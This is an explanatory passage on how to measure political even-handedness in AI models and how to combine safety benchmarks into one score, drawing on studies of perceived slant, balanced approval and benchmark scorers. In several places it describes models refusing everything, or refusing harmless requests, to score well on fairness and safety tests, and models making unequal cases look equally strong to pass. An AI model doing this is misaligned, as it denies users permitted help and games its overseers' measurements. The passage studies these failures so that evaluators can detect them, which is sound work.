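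An evaluator could instead judge each answer against the best honest case for its side. The first model used all 8 studies for one side and both studies for the other, so both its answers would get full marks. The second used only 2 of the 8 studies for one side but both for the other, so the scores would reveal its unequal treatment. Experts would have to write or review the best case for every request, however. It would take less work to use opposed requests only for questions of value and to score factual claims for accuracy.

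Unequal evidence also makes very high scores ambiguous. If the evidence were clearly unequal in 5% of the pairs, and the grader noticed, a model that made the best honest case for each side could score at most 95%. A score of 98% or 99% therefore means that such pairs are rare, that the grader overlooks the difference, or that the model makes the two cases look equally strong anyway.

### Equal length and equal caution

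Two 400-word essays can differ in usefulness. If all 400 words of one essay support the position its user requested, but 200 words of the other are rebuttals to the requested position, the second user gets half as much supporting argument. Anthropic warns that comparing length alone would also miss a difference in how persuasive the wording is.

Amayuelas and colleagues checked by hand 12 pairs on which Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini disagreed. They sided with Gemini, which had marked the help as unequal, in 11 of the pairs. In these 11, the opposing answer changed the question, rebutted each argument right after listing it, attributed the arguments to stereotypes, or otherwise avoided making the requested case. GPT-5.4 mini passed them because both answers contained plenty of text.

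Counting caveats can't replace judging quality either. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of its pairs even though it hedged more on the opposing side. A caveat can be a courtesy, a correction or a way of undermining the argument, and counting them doesn't distinguish between these uses. Equal caution can also be misleading. In the rent example, "the evidence is limited" would be fair in an essay backed by two studies but would understate the evidence in one backed by eight.

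A model can score perfectly on equal willingness by refusing every request, because under the instructions in the language study, a pair passes if the model helps with both requests or declines both. As with distance from neutral, a refusal rate therefore has to accompany the score.

### Equal help on request and one-sided answers otherwise

A model can argue both sides of an issue equally well on request and still favor one side when asked an open question. Suppose that the old and new versions of the model write equally good essays for higher and lower immigration. When a user asks "What should the country do about immigration?", the old version sets out both sides, while the new one argues for lower immigration in six answers out of ten. Both versions would get the same even-handedness score, so the score wouldn't reveal the change that worried the programming team.

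Anthropic's test includes some requests for opinions, such as whether the model would support a policy, but the grader compares how helpful the two answers are. A model could favor more immigration in both answers, argue equally well each time, and pass. Anthropic separately wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, but a high score on opposed requests is no evidence that it does. A model might also score badly because it refuses to write an essay for lower immigration, yet present both sides fairly whenever someone asks an open question.

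This is one reason tests rank models differently. Claude, Gemini and Grok were within three points of each other on Anthropic's test in 2025. The Washington Post counted the arguments that newer versions volunteered in very short answers, and found that Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Claude and Grok often gave only the left's. The language study compared answers to opposed requests, as Anthropic's test does, but ranked Gemini far above Claude Haiku 4.5. Its models, languages, prompts and grader were different from Anthropic's, and any of these differences could change the order. A company's claim that its chatbot is one of the most even-handed and a newspaper's report that it leans left can therefore both be true.

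The two kinds of test also represent different uses. In the week that Anthropic studied before the 2026 midterm elections, people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. They more often asked for information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people in most election conversations still wanted information as the vote approached, but that they were much more likely to want help with a decision in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few of these users asked for an argument for one side, so what they received depended on which facts and arguments the model included. To test that selection, an evaluator has to look at answers to open questions as well as pairs of essays.

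## Asking people on both sides to judge the answers

Suppose the evaluator has collected the updated model's answers to open questions about immigration. The evaluator can ask people who want more immigration and people who want less to judge the answers, instead of comparing the answers with a neutral point. This avoids having to decide in advance where the middle is, but the evaluator still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their judgments.

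Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, defends this approach in *AI's Political Architecture*. He argues that contested questions have no correct answer against which to measure bias, and that people's perceptions determine whether they trust what a chatbot tells them about politics. He also objects to AI companies using their own models as graders, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A model may be no better at detecting its own slant than a partisan is, and in Hall's research AI graders often disagreed with American readers about which answers were slanted.

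### The slant that readers see

*Perceived slant* is the lean that readers say they see in an answer. Hall measured it in 2025 with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, in a project called Model Slant. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, then had Americans compare the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each.

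One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba said yes, because abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, notes that this answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Readers rated it as left-leaning, an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

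On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller slant in the models of seven. Readers saw the largest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. They rated Google's models the most neutral, with a quarter of the slant they saw in OpenAI's. In a later run covering the major models released by late summer 2025, readers placed Grok furthest to the left.

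The agreement between the parties suggests that readers weren't simply seeing bias against themselves, because Democrats would then have reported a slant to the right. But the ratings measure slant only against the readers' own standards, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They say in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they assess how users perceive the models by default, not what the companies intended.

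The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". Readers, especially Republicans, saw less left-wing slant in these answers, and readers rated their quality higher. This is useful to a developer, but an evaluator can't tell from the ratings whether readers were responding to a fairer choice of arguments or to the cautious vocabulary. The evaluator could find out by adding the same cautious words to a one-sided answer and asking new readers to rate it.

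### Maximum equal approval

A refusal to answer may show no slant at all and still help nobody. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore set a more demanding target. An answer should win as much approval as possible from both sides, and equal amounts from each. They borrow the reasoning from mediation, where neutrality is useful because it keeps the trust of both parties. They call the target *maximum equal approval*, and an evaluator can find it in three steps:

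1. Ask people which side of an issue they are on, show them candidate answers, and average each side's approval on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the two averages for an answer $y$ $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$.
2. Drop every answer that another candidate beats, meaning that the other candidate scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*. Among them, it is possible to please one side more only by pleasing the other less.
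3. From the frontier, pick the answer with the smallest gap between the sides.

If $P$ is the frontier, the chosen answer is

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P}\,|s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

The table applies these steps to four kinds of answer, using average scores from the experiment that Stray and colleagues ran.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side | Gap | On the frontier? |
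|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Gives both sides equal space | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Grok's default answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |

Grok's answer and the balanced answer have equally small gaps, but both sides prefer the balanced one, so step 2 eliminates Grok's. Step 3 then selects the balanced answer. Without step 2, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

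The same comparison can settle some arguments about the immigration update. If people who want more immigration and people who want less both approve of the new version's answers more than the old version's, the update is an improvement by both sides' standards, and we can conclude this without defining a neutral point. But if one side's approval rises from 0.65 to 0.70 while the other's falls from 0.65 to 0.55, neither version is better by both sides' standards, though the old one is better if the goal is equal approval.

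In theory, exactly one point on the frontier gives both sides equal approval if small changes in wording shift approval smoothly and each side likes some answer more than the other side does. In practice, researchers can choose only among the answers they have tested, and a better one may exist that nobody has written.

### An experiment with 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American issues that are mainly about values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue, they searched old polls for a standard question that divides people into two sides. They then took ten prompts per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction.

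Each of the 200 prompts got eight answers of about 150 words, for 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three. Two of these each argued one side, and the third condensed them into a balanced answer, with a paragraph of equal length for each side and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs.

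The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement, with 0.5 for a neutral rating and 0.75 for agreement.

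On every issue, at least one of the eight kinds of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On hate speech and school vouchers, the best ones reached 0.70. People who disagree about a policy can therefore approve of the same answer about it, although the approval was mild. A score of 0.60 is an average rating less than halfway from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", not the share of people who approved.

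Of the 20 issues, the balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 (60%). The default answers of GPT and Gemini came next, with three issues each. The balanced answer also came first on 60% of issues when the researchers measured the gap as a ratio, and when they picked the answer with the highest score from its less satisfied side. Each kind of answer got only about 186 readings per issue, split between the two sides, so chance may have decided some close results.

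The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average. GPT's answers had the largest gap, with approval of 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the other. The same model also wrote the balanced answers, so its default lean isn't due to an inability to write them.

Grok's default answers appear to have almost no lean, but its average gap is a signed measure. Grok's answers did better with the liberal side on abortion and universal basic income, and better with the conservative side on deportation and taxes on the wealthy. To find the average size of the gap, we can use the average score from whichever side approved less, which was 0.56 for Grok. On any issue, the two sides' scores add up to twice the lower score plus the gap, so the average unsigned gap is about

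$$0.60 + 0.61 - 2(0.56) = 0.09.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.08 for Claude, 0.12 for GPT and 0.03 for the balanced answer. On a typical issue, Grok's answers were about as lopsided as Claude's, but the favored side changed more often.

On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that argued its own side. The biggest drop was 26%, among people who thought abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. On moving police funds to social services, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these drops to people who object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

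Ratings of fairness differed from ratings of approval. Participants rated a one-sided answer in their favor about as fair as a balanced one, with the balanced answer scoring at most 2% lower on average. The problem with the one-sided answers became obvious only in the other side's ratings, so an evaluator who asked only one side would have missed it.

### Counting the views that an answer represents

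Many issues have more than two positions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced *Overton pluralism*, in which a model responds to a question with the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a measure called OvertonScore.

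They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions and eight models. Each participant wrote down their own view on three of the questions and voted on statements by other participants. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented their view. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4. If an answer to question $i$ covers $c_i$ of its $w_i$ viewpoints, the score over $n$ questions is

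$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{w_i}.$$

A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the view that laws should be stricter (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The same answer would score about 0.66 on that version, because most participants held one of the two viewpoints it covers.

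The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. On the weighted measure, answers that each covered only the largest group would score 0.52. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score higher, with 0.53.

Stray and colleagues object that OvertonScore always improves when a model adds another perspective. Adding one group's view may lower another group's approval, and long answers are hard to read. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with *validity*, the share of viewpoints in an answer that people support or consider defensible. If people held six viewpoints on gun control, and an answer included all six plus four that nobody holds, its coverage would be 6/6 but its validity only 6/10.

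A model can also look neutral while representing few views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with the Model Slant ratings for the seven models and 15 questions the two studies shared. Models that represented more viewpoints tended to have a larger perceived slant, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem unbiased because it leaves out minority views. That is plausible, but with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

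Surveys like these are hard to repeat for every release. At the rates they report, Stray and colleagues paid participants roughly $17,000 to $22,000 in total. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings on the political questions. They replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception. It scored 0.23 with human ratings, seventh of the eight models, but 0.33 with predicted ratings, which would have put it second. An evaluator could use such predictions to narrow down candidates but should still ask people before publishing a result.

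### When both sides see bias against themselves

Partisans may be poor judges of balance. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favor), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students an average of 6.7, so each group thought the coverage favored the other.

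This is the *hostile media effect*, and Vallone and colleagues found two causes. First, the groups perceived the content differently. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favorable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16%. Second, even students who agreed about the content disagreed about whether it was fair. Someone who believes that the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will consider an even split biased. Students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side, so choosing well-informed judges might make the problem worse.

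The effect doesn't always appear. In a telephone survey before the 1980 presidential election, 66% of 160 voters thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89% thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers had supporters of both candidates rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, perhaps because few of the raters still cared strongly.

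A combined average can hide the effect completely. Giving the two partisan groups in the Beirut study equal weight yields

$$\frac{2.9 + 6.7}{2} = 4.8,$$

which is almost exactly "fair", although neither group thought the coverage was fair. An evaluator who measures perceived slant should therefore report each group's ratings separately.

Stray and colleagues expect the hostile media effect to create a trade-off, because a stronger case for one side will make an answer seem less fair to the other. They reject weakening the arguments to keep everyone calm, and want the strongest fair case for each side. Because no widely accepted test separates fair persuasion from manipulation, they let the people on both sides decide what is fair.

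This method works best if both sides are equally suspicious of AI. Suppose a balanced answer would score 0.70 with each side, but conservatives take 0.10 off every rating because they distrust AI. The scores become 0.60 and 0.70, and making them equal requires a more conservative answer. The side that complains more gets an answer closer to its own view, which gives campaign groups a reason to complain. In the experiment, the two sides' average scores for the balanced answer differed by only 0.01, which showed no sign of a large imbalance. But those participants had little reason to exaggerate, since their ratings did not control a product they used.

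### When approval conflicts with accuracy

An answer that people find neutral can still be wrong. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the decision to each individual. Raters might not approve of that answer, but they could approve of one that repeats a popular myth. If people on both sides of the immigration debate believe the same inflated figure for arrivals, they may prefer an answer that repeats the figure to one that corrects it.

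Stray and colleagues limited their experiment to questions of value, because they think any definition of neutrality has to deal with unresolvable differences in values. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, but point out that most real controversies mix facts and values. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so answers containing them would get less approval, which should push models toward accuracy. They present this as a hypothesis for future work. It seems most likely to hold for falsehoods that help one side, because the other side has a reason to look for them. A falsehood that both sides believe would not lower an answer's approval.

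An evaluator can reduce this risk by first discarding inaccurate answers, then looking for maximum equal approval among the rest. This also limits false balance, although someone must still decide which claims the evidence has settled.

Critics might also say that presenting a harmful view helps spread it. Stray and colleagues reply that a view with enough supporters to create a controversy is no longer fringe, and that people shut out of democratic debate are likely to turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases like incitement to imminent violence.

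### Who counts as a side

The evaluator still influences the result when people judge the answers, because someone has to sort those people into groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues got six viewpoints on whether the government should impose stricter gun control measures or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Stray and colleagues used the same question but divided people into two sides. Someone who wants background checks but no bans on particular weapons has to pick a side, and their ratings are then averaged with the rest of that side's, so the result doesn't show them separately.

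Sorting people by their position on each issue is still better than sorting them by party. Most participants in the experiment held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between left and right. Sorting by party would have put many people on the wrong side of the issue they were judging.

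For future work, Stray and colleagues suggest using proportionally representative clustering to find the sides. If researchers want $k$ sides from a population of $n$ people, this method guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least $n/k$ people. With 1,000 people and four sides, a group of 250 would be guaranteed representation, but a group of 100 would not. The guarantee depends on how many people hold a view, not on how good its arguments are. Researchers still have to choose $k$, and a larger $k$ protects smaller groups but makes the answers longer.

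### Equal or proportional approval

Equal approval gives a small group a lot of influence once it counts as a side. If 90% of people are on one side and 10% on the other, each member of the smaller side has nine times as much effect on the result as each member of the larger side. Stray and colleagues defend equal approval with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that people should choose fair rules without knowing which position they will occupy.

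They also consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves existing inequalities. They reply that minorities often have less power, so giving each member of a minority more weight usually helps the weaker side. They add that favoring one side would drive the other to a different source of information, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. The point about minorities has clear exceptions. Wealthy people, for example, are a powerful minority, and if most opponents of a wealth tax were wealthy, equal approval would give them extra influence over answers about it.

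Stray and colleagues mention the alternative of making approval proportional to the size of each side. Taken literally, this leads to strange results. If 80% of people support a policy, their approval should be four times the approval of the policy's opponents. But in the experiment, even answers that argued only one side had an average approval of about 0.75 from that side and 0.47 from the other, a ratio of 1.6. A completely one-sided answer would therefore be the available answer closest to a ratio of four.

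A gentler version gives every person equal weight and picks the answer with the highest average approval. Let $p$ be the share of people on the conservative side. Using the scores in the table of four answers, the conservative answer beats the balanced one only if

$$0.74p + 0.48(1-p) > 0.68p + 0.69(1-p), \qquad \text{so } p > 0.78.$$

The threshold for the liberal answer is also 78%. If neither side has more than about 78% of the people, equal approval and average approval both select the balanced answer. On more lopsided issues, average approval would let the model argue for the majority, but equal approval would not.

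## Combining results into one safety score

By now the evaluator has many separate results for the updated model, including refusal rates, a truthfulness score, its lean on immigration, and approval ratings from people on both sides. The managers who decide on the release would like one number. A *composite score* combines several results, usually as a weighted average. If $s_k$ is the model's score on item $k$ and $w_k$ is that item's weight, the composite is

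$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \text{with } \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

The sum measures safety only if a higher $s_k$ is better on every item, so anyone who adds a contested dimension has to decide which direction is better.

### One contested item can reverse a ranking

Two hypothetical models both refuse 90% of harmful requests. Model A answers 80% of a set of factual questions truthfully, and Model B answers 82%. A agrees with 70% of a set of left-leaning statements, and B agrees with 40%. If the three scores have equal weight in the composite, the ranking depends on whether the evaluator counts agreement with those statements as better.

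| Treatment of the political item | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count agreement as good | 0.80 | 0.71 | A |
| Count disagreement as good | 0.67 | 0.77 | B |
| Reward closeness to an even split | 0.77 | 0.84 | B |
| Leave the item out | 0.85 | 0.86 | B, barely |

For the third row, the evaluator replaces the share of agreement $p$ with $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$. This is 1 for a model that agrees half the time and 0 for one that always agrees or always disagrees, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.8. Either developer could honestly publish a result that favors its own model, since A scores higher in the first row and B scores higher in the others.

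Rewarding an even split assumes that 0.5 is the neutral point, so it is less impartial than it looks. An evaluator who believes that a typical voter would agree with 60% of these statements might reward closeness to 0.6 instead, and A would then lead by 0.83 to 0.77. A model that answered at random would also get close to full marks for an even split.

In the first row, A leads by 0.093. The political item adds 0.100 to that lead, truthfulness subtracts 0.007, and refusal adds nothing because the models are tied on it. All three items have the same weight, but the political item decides the ranking because the models differ most on it. This could easily happen with real models if the leading ones score about equally on the items with an agreed better direction.

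Even a small weight can be enough. If the political item has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, A leads when

$$0.85(1-w) + 0.70w > 0.86(1-w) + 0.40w, \qquad \text{so } w > 0.032.$$

An evaluator who gave politics 5% of the score, thinking that this would hardly matter, would still have put A first.

### Choosing the items

The choice of which benchmarks to include affects a combined safety score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, five of which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A plain average would therefore give refusal five eighths of the weight, although nobody had decided that it deserved that much.

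Averaging over questions instead of benchmarks gives longer benchmarks more weight. After the researchers removed questions that didn't distinguish between models, 5,067 remained. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, supplied 1,318 of them, or 26%. HarmBench, one of the refusal tests, supplied 296, or 6%. Pooling the questions would therefore give OR-Bench-Hard more than four times the weight of HarmBench.

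Some safety benchmarks include political views. Siu and colleagues put them in the same category as commonsense morality and score left-leaning answers higher, though only by convention. On nearly all the other datasets in their benchmark, a higher score is meant to be better, so averaging all the raw scores could accidentally reward left-leaning answers.

Risks left out of a combined score are harder to notice. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed specify which risks they cover. A score that combines the others could have large gaps that readers can't see.

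### Deciding which answers are safe

Two evaluators can ask the same questions and still label the answers differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effects of the questions and the labels. They split each of five benchmarks, all of which base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies, into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the AI judge and the rules it follows. They then had 13 open models answer every prompt once and applied all five scorers to the same answers.

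On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labeled 97% of the models' answers unsafe, because it counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, labeled about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The other three scorers labeled 29%, 35% and 45% unsafe. In a composite where higher is safer, the same answers could therefore contribute an average of 0.03 or 0.88, depending on the scorer.

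Across the whole study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive, since it held for only 8 of the 13 models. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks throughout, but one model trained for finance moved across nine of the 13 places.

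They also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular harms. If two benchmarks measure the same thing under the label "fraud", a model that ranks well on fraud in one should rank well on fraud in the other. This agreement should be stronger than the agreement between fraud and other harms within a single benchmark, because rankings within a benchmark can agree as a result of its prompts and judge. The table gives average rank correlations for six of their ten categories.

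| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud and adult content pass the test by small margins, and malware narrowly fails. The last three categories fail badly. A model's rank on political campaigning in one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on political campaigning in another, and a worse predictor than its ranks on unrelated harms in that second benchmark. Averaging the benchmarks' scores in such a category would combine different definitions of harm under one name.

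Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe this analysis as exploratory. They matched categories by their labels, so the benchmarks may have tested quite different behavior, and the models were mostly small. Helping with a campaign is also different from leaning left or right. Still, when they read the prompts that divided the scorers most, they found that models often refused on subjects such as race and politics but added an explanation. Scorers with broad ethical rules could label such an answer unsafe, while others accepted it as a refusal. This pattern probably affects other contested topics.

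A small detail in a grader's instructions can have a political slant. Siu and colleagues tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, with instructions from an earlier benchmark. The only example in these instructions is a chatbot that reinforces climate skepticism for a user who read about it in a conservative newspaper. The evidence on climate change is strong, so labeling that behavior as bad is easy to defend, but a grader given only this example may be more likely to flag flattery of conservatives than of liberals. An evaluator could check for this by replacing the example with one about a myth from a liberal magazine and regrading the same answers.

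### Deciding which end is up

Two tests can each have a sensible direction and still pull against each other in an average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues investigated this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In their version, the probability that model $m$ gives the answer that the benchmark rewards on question $j$ is

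$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded answer.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked at how these abilities varied together across 134 models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. They are more confident that there are at least two factors than that there is a third, but in either case the benchmarks do not measure safety as a single property.

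HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests. Its correlations with the other two were −0.67 and −0.77, because models that refuse more tend to refuse more of everything. The average of the three correlations is

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.67 - 0.77}{3} \approx -0.18.$$

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score means refusing more harmless requests, makes the two negative correlations positive and raises the average to 0.78. The composite also becomes easier to estimate. With 25 well-chosen questions, the researchers could reproduce the models' ranking on the reversed composite with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 on the original.

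Fonseca Rivera and colleagues present this as correcting an incoherent average. The correction is statistically right, but the corrected composite measures how strict a model is, not how well it behaves. The difference is clearest for three extreme models.

| Model | Original average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Refuses everything | 0.67 | 1.00 |
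| Answers everything | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The original average ranks the ideal model first, but the reversed one ranks it behind a model that refuses to help anybody. Even the original average somewhat favors refusal. A model that refuses everything scores twice as high as one that answers everything, because two tests reward refusing and only one rewards answering. The researchers warn that a model can raise its combined safety score by refusing indiscriminately.

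They found another conflict, between AHB and TruthfulQA, where models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.56). They classify AHB, the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, as a test of refusing harmful requests. The title of the paper that introduced it mentions "stylistic robustness", so it apparently tests whether models still refuse when a request is written in an unusual style. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Both have an agreed better direction, at least where the requests are clearly harmful and the facts are clear. People may disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, but hardly anyone wants a model to be less truthful for its own sake.

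A negative correlation is therefore no sign that a dimension is contested, and a positive one is no sign that people agree. Nor can item response theory determine which end of a scale is better. If we swap the labels "safe" and "unsafe" on every question, the probability of the newly rewarded answer is

$$1 - \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big) = \sigma\big(a_j((-\theta_m) - (-b_j))\big).$$

This is the same model with the signs of all the abilities and difficulties reversed, and it fits the answers exactly as well.

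An evaluator might choose which answers to a political item count as safe by checking how they correlate with the other items in the score. Suppose the models that refuse the most harmful requests also happen to lean left. Left-leaning answers would then count as safe. If next year's strictest models lean right, the same procedure would count right-leaning answers as safe instead.

### Scoring partial answers

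Many answers are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. HELM Safety, a framework that runs several safety benchmarks under common rules, scores a safe answer 1, a harmful one 0 and an ambiguous one 0.5. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined how the 0.5 affects the rankings of 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters. They kept the answers and labels the same, but changed the value of an ambiguous answer to 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or dropped ambiguous answers.

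GPT-4o labeled 55% of the HarmBench answers from 16 of the models ambiguous, and a model's rank on that benchmark varied by an average of 7.4 places across these treatments. On a set of simple, obviously unsafe prompts, only 6% of answers were ambiguous, and a model's rank varied by less than one place. On AirBench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, models with at least 7 billion parameters gave far fewer ambiguous answers than smaller ones, so their safety rankings probably vary less.

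The "ambiguous" label also covers very different answers. On HarmBench, it includes any answer that neither complies nor clearly refuses, so a small model can get half a point for gibberish. Shaik and colleagues suggest reporting the share of ambiguous answers and multiplying the average score by the share of answers that are not ambiguous. If a model gives 40% safe answers and 60% ambiguous ones, its average is 0.70 but its adjusted score is 0.28. The adjusted score is useful as a warning that the evidence is weak, though the researchers don't present it as a measure of how safe the model is.

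On political questions, even the best models often give an answer that takes no side, so the choice matters there too. Return to Model B, which agreed with 40% of the left-leaning statements. Suppose that it never disagreed with one, and that in the other 60% of cases it set out both sides. Its political score is

- 0.40 if a two-sided answer counts as 0
- 0.70 if it counts as 0.5
- 1.00 if the evaluator drops two-sided answers.

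If A always takes a side, its score stays at 0.70 under all three rules. If agreement counts as good, A scores 0.80 under every rule, while B scores 0.71 under the first, 0.81 under the second and 0.91 under the third. A therefore leads under the first rule and B leads under the other two. The evaluator can reverse the ranking by switching rules, even if the labels, weights and directions stay the same.

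### Setting the weights

The weights in a combined score determine how much a gain on one item offsets a loss on another. A plain average weights the three items equally, so a ten-point rise in agreement with left-leaning statements makes up for a ten-point fall in refusals of harmful requests. Few people of any political view would accept that trade if asked directly.

Yu and colleagues recommend basing weights on the risks that users actually face. One way is to multiply a model's failure rate in each category by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of requests were of the first kind and 0.14% of the second, which gives

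$$0.022 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.00001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.049 \times 0.0014 \approx 0.00007.$$

Hate has about twice the failure rate of self-harm but six times the estimated exposure. Frequency alone isn't enough, since a rare failure can be much worse than a common one. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

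The researchers tried out their advice on chatbots' replies to American teenagers with mental health problems. Experts helped them assign weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 to four levels of severity, and they also accounted for how many teenagers use each chatbot. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT.

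The researchers call these estimates rough, but they illustrate that the right weights depend on the question. A health official deciding where to intervene first should care about the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot should care about the rate per conversation, on which the two models were tied.

How often a contested item comes up can indicate how much a shift would matter, but not whether it would be good or bad. An evaluator might weight the political item by the share of American conversations with Claude that touch on political topics, which was 5.75% in Anthropic's study. That weight is above the 3.2% threshold, so Model A would rank first if agreement counts as good. Usage data would make the weight look objective, but the ranking would still depend on whether the evaluator counted agreement as good or bad.

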